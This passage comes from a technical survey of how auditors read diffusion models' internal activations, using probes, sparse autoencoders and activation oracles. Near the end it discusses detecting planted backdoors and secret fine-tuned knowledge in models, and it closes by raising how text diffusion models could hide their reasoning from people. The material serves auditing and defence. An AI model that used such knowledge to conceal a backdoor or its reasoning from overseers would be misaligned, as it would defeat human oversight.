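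The auditor has to measure accuracy on images the probe has not seen. With vectors of 1,280 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit 1,281 images perfectly, even if their labels are random. Zaleska and colleagues trained one probe that was right on 74% of its training examples but only 57% of new ones, where guessing would give 50%. If the probe reads individual positions, all the positions from one image should go into the same set, either training or test, because neighbouring positions are often nearly identical.

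Three further controls help to rule out other explanations:

- Random weights. The auditor trains the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Its accuracy shows how much a probe can extract without anything the model has learned.
- The network's input. A probe on the input shows whether the property was readable before the network did any work. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* uses controls of this kind. It also gives the network no class label, so that a probe for an image's class can't simply read the label back.
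- The prompt. A probe for violence may have learned to recognise the word "blood". Testing it on images from prompts with the same wording but different results would reveal this.

A probe that passes these tests shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and everything later in the network depends only on the first. A probe could read the second perfectly, yet changing it would have no effect on the image. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) makes the same general point about decoding. To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor can change the activation along the probe's direction. If the model does use it, the image should change as predicted, and by more than it does when the activation is changed by the same amount in a random direction.

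If a probe fails to decode a property, that is also weak evidence that the property is absent. The information may be in another layer, in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or in a few positions whose signal was lost when activations were averaged across positions. A probe finds only properties that the auditor has labelled, whereas sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, and some newer tools let the auditor ask open-ended questions about activations.

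### Depth and objects in the early steps

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used probes, controls and interventions to test whether Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had learned from flat images without depth labels, represents the layout of a scene internally. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and kept 617, using 246 for training and 371 for testing. Existing vision models labelled the main object in each finished image and the relative depth of every pixel. The researchers trained separate probes for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step.

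For the main object, they scored each probe by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

| Activations read | Dice score for the main object | Average error for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Image compressor, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
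| Image compressor, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Best result with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The probes on the denoising network were almost as accurate after five steps as at the end, and they could outline the main object at step 2. The comparison with the image compressor suggests that the denoising network had computed the layout, since a probe could not easily read the layout from the latent itself. The depth-estimation model failed on pictures decoded from the latents until step 11.

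That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of reading activations. Chen and colleagues decoded the noisy latent at each step, but an auditor can also decode the clean estimate, which shows a rough layout much earlier. The researchers also removed images that were distorted, lacked depth or had no main object that the vision model could find, so the scores apply to fairly clear scenes.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information by shifting the outline of each main object 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 attempts, the median Dice score between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. A similar change to the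 depth map reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. The objects moved roughly as intended, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than the accuracy of the probes. Changes at later steps could not effectively move the objects, so an auditor who intervened only near the end might wrongly conclude that the representation had no effect.

### The best noise level for reading

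To read activations from an existing image, an auditor must first choose how much noise to add to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* that probes for an image's class are most accurate at an intermediate noise level rather than the lowest.

They explain the peak with a simplified model in which each image has a large part that identifies its class and a smaller part made up of irrelevant detail. Let $\sigma$ be the amount of noise and $\delta$ the relative size of the detail. As long as the class remains clear, an ideal denoising network keeps these fractions of the two parts:

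$$\text{class part: }\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\qquad\text{detail: }\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and a little noise ($\sigma = 0.1$), the network keeps 99% of the class part and 80% of the detail. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it keeps 80% of the class part but only 14% of the detail, so the class stands out more. With much more noise, the network can no longer identify the image's class, and the probe's accuracy falls.

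The layer and noise level that work best for reading class may not be the best for other properties. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, earlier research on matching parts of images found that the best layer and noise level depend on the task. A faint watermark, for example, may be easiest to read with very little noise. An auditor will usually have to try many combinations, and the best of several hundred probes will look good partly by luck. The auditor should therefore measure the final accuracy on a further set of images that was not used to choose the probe.

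Li and colleagues also found that the peak disappears when a model memorises its training data. They trained U-Nets on between 256 and 32,768 small images. With the larger training sets, accuracy rose and then fell as they added noise, but with the smallest it only fell. The same change occurred during the training of a model on 4,096 images. The peak was clear until the model had processed about 7.5 million images, counting repeats, and it faded as the model began to reproduce its training data. A developer could use the curve to decide when to stop training, but it describes the model as a whole and does not identify which images the model has memorised.

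### Where the model settles what the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify gender, age or race, but the finished picture usually shows all three. Zaleska and colleagues used probes to find where in the network these attributes become readable. They generated images from neutral prompts, labelled them with a classifier, and trained probes on the averaged activations of each layer at each timestep.

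In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes for gender were more accurate after self-attention layers than after the cross-attention layers that bring in the text, and most accurate near the middle of the network. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the starting noise determines the gender of the person in the image, since the prompt doesn't specify it. Self-attention would then spread small random cues across the image until they are consistent, so that hair in one area matches a face in another.

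They tested this by pushing activations along the directions the probes found, choosing male or female at random with equal probability. They then measured how far the resulting gender split was from even. The original model scored 0.564, or about 90% of one gender and 10% of the other. Intervening after self-attention lowered the score to 0.085, or about 56% to 44%. Intervening after cross-attention in the same blocks lowered it only to 0.365, or about 76% to 24%.

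The choice of layers also affected the quality of the pictures. In Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers tried to turn 100 pictures of "the USA president" into pictures of Barack Obama. Steering the 20 layers with the most accurate probes succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 layers succeeded 91% of the time but changed the rest of the picture much more. The method also works in FLUX, where steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%.

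Gender became readable later in generation than the layout that Chen and colleagues studied. Zaleska and colleagues left the first 15 timesteps unchanged because their probes were less accurate at those steps. The two studies used different samplers and types of probes, so their step numbers are not directly comparable, but the order fits the general pattern that broad features appear before details.

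A probe trained on explicit prompts, such as "a photo of a man", can be a useful starting point for detecting choices that the model makes by default, but an auditor should measure its error rates on neutral prompts before relying on it. Zaleska and colleagues found that the model's activations differ between the two cases. When a neutral prompt happened to produce a man, a new probe could distinguish its activations from those of an explicit prompt 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For younger people the figure was 89%. The researchers take this as evidence of separate internal mechanisms, but the prompts contain different words, which would change the activations on their own. Directions learned from explicit prompts reduced gender bias about as well as directions learned from neutral ones, with scores of 0.087 and 0.089, although they changed the pictures slightly more.

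## Decomposing activations with sparse autoencoders

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find things nobody was looking for. Researchers used SAEs widely on language models before trying them on image generators.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depend on an assumption called the superposition hypothesis, which *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) also adopts. The hypothesis is that a network represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers. This is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at a time. An SAE is meant to recover those directions and show which are active.

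### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $s$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Tinaz and colleagues use this version:

$$s=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b))\big)\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives one feature's score, and $b$ is a learned offset. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, and the top-k rule keeps only the $k$ highest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a feature contributes to the activation. Training adjusts all these values to minimise the squared reconstruction error:

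$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

For example, at one position in a picture of a fox, the activation minus the offset might be (2, 0.5, 1). The dictionary has four features, $k$ is 2, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction | Score | After ReLU | After top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Orange | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
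| Snow | (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder adds twice the fur direction to the orange direction and gets (2, 0, 1). The reconstruction omits the trace of grass, so the loss is 0.5², or 0.25.

Tinaz and colleagues train SAEs on activations of 1,280 numbers, using dictionaries of 5,120 features and a $k$ of 10 or 20. Training one SAE on images from 200,000 prompts took between 20 minutes and an hour on a single graphics card. A feature that never reaches the top $k$ gets no training signal and stays unused, or "dead". To revive dead features, they add a second, smaller loss that trains the features that have been inactive longest to reconstruct the error that the active features leave.

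With 20 active features, their SAEs explain only 45% to 65% of the variance in the activations the model computes with a prompt. The unexplained variance hardly matters for image editing, because an editor can add a feature's direction to the original activation and leave the rest unchanged. It matters much more in an audit, because even if no feature in the dictionary looks suspicious, the suspicious content may be in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

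### Naming features and testing their effects

Training produces numbered features without names. Most researchers name a feature by looking at what activates it most strongly, and they have automated this in several ways:

- Object outlines. Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to outline the objects in them. They named a feature after an object if the feature's active area matched the outline well enough. Their measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap divided by the combined area, and the threshold was 0.5.
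- Written explanations. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, gave a vision-language model several images with the active areas painted blue and asked what they had in common. They then checked whether the explanation let the same model pick out other images that activate the feature.
- Text search. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, represent each feature by the average of the 64 image patches that activate it most, using a model similar to CLIP. A search for "red dress" then returns the feature whose average is closest.

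These methods favour common content. An object detector can't identify something it wasn't trained to detect, and the text search leaves out any feature active in fewer than 64 of the reference images. A feature that responds only to a backdoor's trigger could easily remain unnamed, so an auditor should examine rare and unnamed features separately.

A name describes what a feature occurs with, which may differ from what it does. To test its effect, the researcher adds or subtracts the feature's direction $d$ during generation:

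$$h'=h+\beta d$$

In the fox example, setting $\beta$ to −1 for the orange feature changes the activation from (2, 0.5, 1) to (2, 0.5, 0). If the fox loses its colour and little else changes, the feature probably helped to produce the colour. Deleting "orange" from the feature list and decoding the result would give (2, 0, 0), which also removes the grass, so Tinaz and colleagues edit the original activation instead.

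An auditor usually wants to know whether the model relied on a feature in a particular picture. Removing the feature at its natural strength is a more informative test of this than finding a direction that produces a desired effect, which is enough for image editing.

### Which layer and position to read

With a language model, researchers typically choose a layer and train the SAE on one vector per token. With a diffusion model, they must also choose a timestep and, if the model uses guidance, whether to take activations from the pass with the prompt or the one without it. Most treat each image position as a separate example. Tinaz and colleagues use activations from the U-Net bottleneck, an 8 × 8 grid, so one image provides 64 examples per timestep.

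Good reconstruction does not show that an auditor has chosen the right activations. Tinaz and colleagues explained up to 78% of the variance in activations from the pass without the prompt, more than in those from the pass with it. But features from the pass with the prompt were better at locating objects.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) compared layers by running photographs through several models with an empty prompt. They averaged each layer's activations over all positions, trained SAEs on the averages and checked whether the ten images that most activated each feature belonged to the same class. Their score is the standard deviation of those images' class labels, so a lower score means a purer feature.

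In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the best layer depended on the task. For breeds of cats and dogs, a layer in the second half of the U-Net scored 8.6 and the bottleneck 9.5. For the broader categories of Caltech-101, such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck scored 9.4 and the later layer 21.3. In the pet images, the bottleneck features often grouped animals by pose or position in the frame, while the later layer's features grouped them by breed.

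The score is flawed because it treats class labels as numbers. Mixing classes 1 and 2 looks much purer than mixing classes 1 and 37, although the numbering doesn't reflect how similar the classes are. However, a separate test supports the result for pets. Small classifiers trained on the activations identified the breed 88.6% of the time from the later layer and 70.0% from the bottleneck.

In a diffusion transformer, the purest features for pets came from block 14, near the middle of the network. A classifier on that block also reached 88.6%. However, the transformer's activations did not clearly show where objects were in an image, as the U-Net's did. An auditor may therefore have more trouble locating a small object in a transformer, even if the model represents the object's class equally well.

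### One SAE for each timestep

Tinaz and colleagues train separate SAEs for the first, middle and last denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to allow for changes in the activations. They also train separate SAEs for each of three blocks, for the passes with and without the prompt, and for two values of $k$, which makes 36 in all.

The researchers used the features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear in the finished image. On 5,000 new prompts, predictions from the bottleneck at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects' actual outlines. Accuracy rose until about the middle of generation and then levelled off.

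Chen and colleagues did not compare their probes with the decoded clean estimate. Tinaz and colleagues found no visible trace of the final picture in that estimate at the first step, so the activations add information there. But the prediction is rough. Marking the entire image would already score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it.

To test whether the features control the image, the researchers tried to move ten kinds of object, such as dogs and books, into a chosen quarter of it. They also tried to impose three visual styles, such as cartoon, on images generated from 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as successful if it raised the CLIP similarity between the image and the style's name.

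| When the edit was applied | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Overall change from style edits (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of denoising | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Random placement would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so only the early edits controlled the layout well. The style results are less clear, because even a slight increase in similarity counted as a success. Late edits succeeded 78% of the time but mostly changed minor textures. Early edits often rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style.

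The strength of these edits also limits what they prove. The early layout edits used a strength of 4,000, ten times the value for the middle stage. This strength is multiplied by the length of the feature vector already at each position, so the edit overwhelms the position's normal content. Tinaz and colleagues think the edits must be this strong because information bypasses them through the U-Net's skip connections and the pass without the prompt. The results show that a direction can move an object when pushed far outside its normal range, which is weaker evidence that the model uses that direction in ordinary generation.

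Xu and colleagues make this easier to judge by setting the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the same layer and step. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not bring the edited object closer to the description, but it nearly doubled the changes elsewhere in the image. An auditor can start with small edits and check that the activations stay within the range seen in normal generation.

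### Following features across timesteps

Each SAE has its own dictionary, so feature 1,722 at the middle step has no connection to feature 1,722 at the last. Tinaz and colleagues had to match features across steps by how similar their names were. Later designs use one dictionary for all timesteps.

In *TIDE*, a time-aware SAE for diffusion transformers, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) rescale and shift each activation according to the timestep before encoding it:

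$$h_{\text{mod}}=h\,(1+\text{scale}(t))+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift, so the dictionary can stay the same while the typical size of the activations changes. This network starts from the part of the diffusion model that does a similar job.

Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on PixArt, a text-to-image transformer. On new images, the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations was 0.935 with an ordinary SAE and 0.944 with the time-aware one. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions helped more, raising the similarity to 0.962 for the ordinary SAE and 0.964 for the time-aware one. But these SAEs keep 5% of 73,728 features active, or about 3,700 per position, compared with 10 or 20 for Tinaz and colleagues. An auditor would find such a long list of features much harder to read.

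A stricter test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and see how the images change. With the time-aware SAE at block 28, the last block, this raised PixArt's FID (lower is better) only from 7.30 to 7.34. At block 4, FID rose to 10.49 and the score for following complex prompts fell from 0.412 to 0.141, so the SAE there had evidently lost information that the model needs. An auditor should run this test before relying on a dictionary, because a high average similarity can hide such losses.

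The time-aware design also did not help in every setting. With the default settings, it gave an FID of 7.45, compared with 7.93 for an ordinary SAE. At block 27, however, the ordinary SAE did better, with 7.34 compared with 7.64.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, train a single SAE on whole sequences of activations. For each image position they join the activations from six timesteps into one long vector, so that every feature describes a course of change over time. Most of this vector is repetition, because a linear formula can predict about two thirds of the variance in the later activations from the preceding ones. They therefore keep the first activation and replace each later one with the part that the formula fails to predict:

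$$r_i=h_i-(W_i h_{i-1}+c_i)$$

Suppose a necklace appears at the fourth timestep and then stays. In the original sequence, it affects the fourth, fifth and sixth activations. In the new sequence, it mainly affects the fourth, because the formula can predict that it will stay. One feature, active only at the fourth timestep, can then represent the necklace's arrival.

To test this, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt partway through generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four switching times, then trained a classifier to predict when the switch happened from the change in the features. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

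| Design | Same features at every step | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance of activations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualised sequence (ReSAE) | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Original sequence | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| Separate SAE per step, on the unpredicted parts | No | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| One shared SAE, applied to each step | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% |

Separate SAEs were the most accurate at identifying when the switch happened, partly because each of their features belongs to only one timestep. ReSAE was the most accurate of the designs that let a researcher follow a feature through generation, although it explained less of the activations than the SAE trained on the original sequence. The design with the lowest reconstruction error is therefore not necessarily the most useful.

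The dating test alone does not justify using an SAE, because a classifier on the raw difference between the activations was right 51% of the time, better than one on ReSAE's features. ReSAE's advantage is that an auditor can trace the change to a few features and see when they act. Using the five features that changed most and no trained classifier, ReSAE dated the switch correctly in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the SAE trained on the original sequence.

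Yeung and colleagues also tested a transformer, switching the image's class at one of three times. With five features, accuracy was 62% for ReSAE and 54% for an SAE modelled on TIDE. But a classifier given only the total size of the change in the TIDE-style features was 90% accurate. When the researchers removed the size information, the two designs performed about equally well with five features.

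An auditor could use ReSAE to find the step at which a suspicious change enters an image, then examine that step in detail. The five features most informative about an edit did not indicate what kind of edit it was. The choice of design mattered little for editing, since most differences in how well the designs steered were within the margin of error when the overall change to the image was the same.

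### Dead features and other dictionaries in FLUX

Large transformers create another training problem. Shabalin and colleagues trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, which has 12 billion parameters and can generate an image in one step. In their first attempts, more than 99% of the features were dead, even though the SAEs explained over 60% of the variance. Most of the variance in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, so an SAE can reduce its loss by representing those and ignoring the rest.

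The researchers reduced the dead features to under 30% by rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance. Rescaling could also help an auditor find behaviour that causes only small changes in the activations. Someone who checked only the reconstruction error would have missed the dead features. Xu and colleagues also found that some accurate SAEs used little of their dictionary, in a study of 150 SAEs on two other transformers.

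An SAE is worth the trouble only if its features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. Shabalin and colleagues used their automatic explanations to compare the neurons with the features of a 64,000-feature SAE, and found that the SAE's features were generally easier to interpret. A few neurons still scored extremely well and responded to areas with a consistent meaning, so an auditor with little time could look for such neurons first.

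They also tried inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which uses recorded activations as its dictionary. The algorithm goes through the data and adds any activation that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. It can build a dictionary in minutes, and the dictionary generally reconstructed FLUX's activations better than an SAE of similar size. An auditor can trace every entry to a position in a particular image.

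The two methods had about the same automatic interpretability scores, but the researchers saw a difference when they looked at the features. The ITDA entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. An auditor looking for a forbidden object might therefore prefer the SAE, even though its reconstructions are less accurate.

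Steering FLUX worked only in suitable contexts. For example, a feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Editing all seven denoising steps produced visible flaws, so the researchers edited only the first five. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked but sometimes removed only small details. For auditors, the visible flaws matter less than the fact that a feature with no effect on one prompt may still affect another.

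### Matching features to named concepts

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *CASL* that the images that activate a feature most are a poor basis for naming it, because visual properties occur together. A smile, for example, changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes at once. They first train an SAE without labels on the U-Net bottleneck, then use 1,000 real images to learn which features help produce a named change. They use CLIP, as Kwon and colleagues did, to check whether an edit changed the picture as intended.

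Each edit's score is the average change in the chosen property divided by the average change in other properties. Editing the single best feature for smiling scored 4.5, meaning the smile changed 4.5 times as much as the other properties did on average. The method of Kwon and colleagues scored 3.2, and the best of the other editing methods scored 3.4. The advantage is uncertain because there were only 32 images per property and the standard deviations were about 2. For big noses, the lead was only 1.06 to 1.04.

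He and colleagues also tested whether the same features can detect the property in a face, a question that the bottleneck edits of Kwon and colleagues had not answered. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on the features that best matched it, using equal numbers of faces with and without the concept.

| Property | Accuracy with 1 feature | With 4 features | With 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
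| Smiling | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Big nose | 68% | 74% | 82% |
| Young | 66% | 76% | 86% |
| No beard | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| Blond hair | 68% | 84% | 94% |

The best number of features to use depends on the purpose. Smile edits were most precise with one feature, and each additional feature added side effects. Detection improved steadily up to 16 features. An auditor who monitored only the best feature for smiling would misclassify about a third of the faces, and removing that feature might leave most of the information about smiling in place.

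A larger dictionary may also lead an SAE to split a concept more finely, for example into separate features for dog breeds instead of a single feature for dogs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs of different sizes in experiments with Google's Gemini and found that only 59% of the features in a dictionary of 512 had a match in all the larger ones. An editor can use whichever version of a feature works, but an auditor who wants to show that a concept is absent, for instance to check whether developers have erased it, also has to search for the narrower features it may have split into.

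### Features that depend on the training run

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features if they start from different random values. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that 92% of features had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 features, but only 55% did when it had 32,768. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, common features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. This is a serious problem for auditors, because the features they look for are often rare, but only a minor inconvenience for editors, who need just one feature that works.

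Rare features can be unstable without being only noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that, in SAEs trained on language models, the unstable features tend to lie in the same small subspaces of activation space in every run. For example, one SAE might describe a plane with features pointing north and east, and another with features pointing northeast and northwest. The two SAEs share no features but describe the same plane. An auditor can therefore train several SAEs and look for groups of related features that span the same subspace each time, even if no single feature recurs. The paper also combined the most repeatable features from several runs into one dictionary without making the reconstruction worse.

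The comparison is meaningful only if the runs are independent. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAEs more consistent, reports that an earlier design appeared stable because every run started with the same values. Most of this evidence comes from outside image generation. Yeung and colleagues, for example, trained only one SAE per variant, so it is unclear how many of their features would reappear in a second run. Before basing a finding on a particular feature in a diffusion model, an auditor should repeat the training with several seeds and report how often the feature, or a close equivalent, appears.

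## Translating intermediate states into words

A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor numbered features, but someone still has to work out what they mean. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question about them as input, and answers in ordinary language. Researchers first built activation oracles to study language models, and in November 2026 Yamamoto and colleagues published one for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With it, an auditor can stop a generation partway and ask what colour a door in the image will be, without first training a linear probe for door colours.

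### How the oracle reads an unfinished image

The oracle consists of an ordinary language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a small network that compresses activations. The small network takes the 32 × 32 grid of vectors that a block outputs, shrinks it to 8 × 8, and converts the resulting 64 vectors to the size of Llama's token vectors. These replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question. Llama processes them as if they were words and writes an answer.

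To train the oracle, Yamamoto and colleagues generated an image from each of 500,000 prompts and recorded activations from three blocks at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote about five questions and answers per image, or about 2.5 million in all. Two were about details stated in the prompt, and three were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of a letter when the prompt specified only the letter. The researchers discarded questions that GPT-5.6 Luna could confidently answer without seeing the prompt or the image. They trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps. Each oracle took about nine days to train on one graphics processor.

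They then asked 6,000 questions about 1,000 new images. To measure how well the oracle could guess, they ran two controls. In one it received no activations, and in the other it received activations from a different question's image. They also gave the same questions to a vision-language model, a language model that accepts pictures, along with the clean estimate decoded at the same step.

| Accuracy at step 6 | Details in the prompt | Details the prompt left open |
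|---|---|---|
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |
| Oracle with no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with shuffled activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model with the decoded image | 24.0% | 43.5% |

The oracle could guess more than a third of the open details from the question alone, so its 66.6% accuracy overstates how much it read from the activations, which added about 31 percentage points. The decoded image helped the vision-language model much less, because many of the details were still blurred or missing at step 6. The oracle also outperformed the vision-language model at steps 13 and 21, but its lead on details in the prompt was especially large at step 6.

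To test whether the oracle had only recovered the prompt from the activations and guessed the rest, Yamamoto and colleagues gave the prompt to a language model, and the prompt and decoded image to the vision-language model. Both models answered 80% to 90% of the questions about the prompt correctly, far more than the oracle, but the oracle beat them on open details at every step. The activations therefore contain information about the final image that is neither in the prompt nor easy to see in the decoded image.

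The latent may already contain this information. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, anyone with the model can find out what the image will show by running the remaining steps. The oracle gives an answer earlier, and at step 6 that answer is right about two thirds of the time.

The comparison also favours the oracle because Yamamoto and colleagues trained it on millions of questions about this image model, but used the vision-language model as released. Training a vision-language model on early estimates from Stable Diffusion might reduce the gap.

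Accuracy on questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while accuracy on questions about texture, clothing and colour improved much more. This matches what researchers found with probes and sparse autoencoders, which is that the layout settles before the details. However, a wrong answer at step 6 could mean either that the model has not settled a detail or that the oracle cannot read it.

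### Checking that the image model uses what the oracle reads

The oracle might rely on accidental patterns in the activations that have no effect on the image. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training a LoRA on the image model to change the oracle's answers. For a pencil sketch, one question was what medium the image was made in, with "Pencil" as the desired answer and "Photography" as the undesired one. For each question, they minimised

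$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-(\ell^+-\ell^-)}\right)$$

where $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the average log-probabilities per token that the oracle gives to the desired and undesired answers. If these are −0.5 and −2.5, the loss is 0.13. If they are the other way round, it is 2.13, so training changes the image model until the oracle prefers "Pencil".

The LoRA produced pencil sketches as well as changing the oracle's answers, which it might not have done if the oracle had been reading meaningless patterns. The researchers tried eight changes, including watercolour style, rain and golden-hour light, and had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether each appeared in the finished images. They compared methods under the same limits on how different the new image could look from the original. At the tightest limit, the success rate was 0.406 with the oracle, 0.164 with the vision-language model in its place, and 0.168 with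 concept sliders, an existing method that trains a LoRA from a pair of contrasting phrases. At the loosest limit, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 0.812 for the oracle and 0.758 for concept sliders.

These rates are probably a little high for all three methods, because the researchers chose each edit's strength on the same 32 prompts they used to report the results. The oracle was also worse than both alternatives at producing minimal compositions under the tightest limit. Still, the steering results are good evidence that the oracle reads something connected to the picture.

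In a second test, the researchers traced the oracle's answers back to parts of the image model. They generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one property, such as whether a door was red or blue. They estimated how much each of 1,375 components, mostly attention heads, contributed to the difference between the oracle's answers. Then they generated the first image again, replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components with their outputs from the second.

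Replacing four components changed the property as intended in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 did so in 86%. The rate for 32 components was 12.5% when they were chosen at random and 60% when they were chosen through the vision-language model. An auditor could use this method to ask about a property in plain words and get a short list of components to examine.

### Using an oracle to look for hidden training

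An auditor would want to know whether someone has planted a backdoor in the model, or what a fine-tuned version was trained to do. Nobody has shown that the oracle of Yamamoto and colleagues can answer such questions. It was trained only on questions about prompts and images, all from a single unmodified model. It would still produce an answer if asked about a backdoor, but none of its training examples connected activations to backdoors.

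The oracle's training data is a poor match for safety audits. The researchers removed prompts that scored high for sexual or otherwise unsafe content from one large source and filtered two others by keyword, so the oracle may be less accurate on the images auditors most want to know about. Fine-tuning the diffusion model could cause further errors by changing its activations. The researchers did not test fine-tuned models, but each oracle's accuracy fell when they used it at timesteps far from the one it was trained on.

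There is more evidence for language models. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested whether four oracles could recover a secret word that models had learned through fine-tuning but did not output. In an equivalent test for image models, an auditor could plant known changes in some copies of a model, leave others clean, and measure how often the oracle finds the change and how often it reports one in a clean copy. Specialised backdoor detectors need the same kind of test.

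### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model can produce a likely answer even when its input contains no relevant information. An oracle asked about the background of a portrait might describe a plain wall because many portraits have one. The answer would read the same whether the oracle had found the wall in the activations or guessed it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented details and vagueness as important problems with current oracles for language models. The paper's four improvements to training produced only marginal gains in ability.

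An explanation can be useful even when most of its claims are unsupported or false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied natural language autoencoders, which turn a language model's activation into text and then try to rebuild the activation from that text. Using explanations from four published versions, another AI model could classify properties of the original text that produced the activation with 79% to 86% accuracy. But 76% to 93% of the explanations' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the original text. For example, one text gave a musician's real name, but the explanation invented several other names.

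The training method partly explains this, because it rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation. A false name may help by indicating that the text is about someone's name. Yamamoto and colleagues trained their oracle on answers based on the actual prompts and images, so its error rate could be quite different, but it can also give plausible false details.

Oracles also don't come with a measure of confidence. In the secret-word tests, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found that the best way to estimate it was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. If the auditor could not list them, the most reliable estimate came from sampling 20 answers and counting how many agreed. Agreement can still mislead if the oracle gives the same wrong answer every time.

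An auditor should check important answers in other ways. Suppose the oracle predicts at step 6 that a door will be red. The auditor can first repeat the question with no activations and with activations from another image. If the answer is still "red", it may not be based on the original activations. The auditor can then finish generating the image and look at the door. To test whether the diffusion model uses the activations given to the oracle, the auditor can replace the relevant components with those from a blue-door image and see whether the door turns blue more often than when random components are replaced.

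This works because the oracle's claim predicts something visible. A claim that the model "was trained to deceive" makes no specific prediction, so the auditor needs to turn it into a testable claim, such as that a certain word in the prompt makes a certain logo appear.

### How text diffusion could hide a model's reasoning

Diffusion models that generate text need less translation, because their intermediate states already consist partly of words. But compared with ordinary language models, they could do more of their reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

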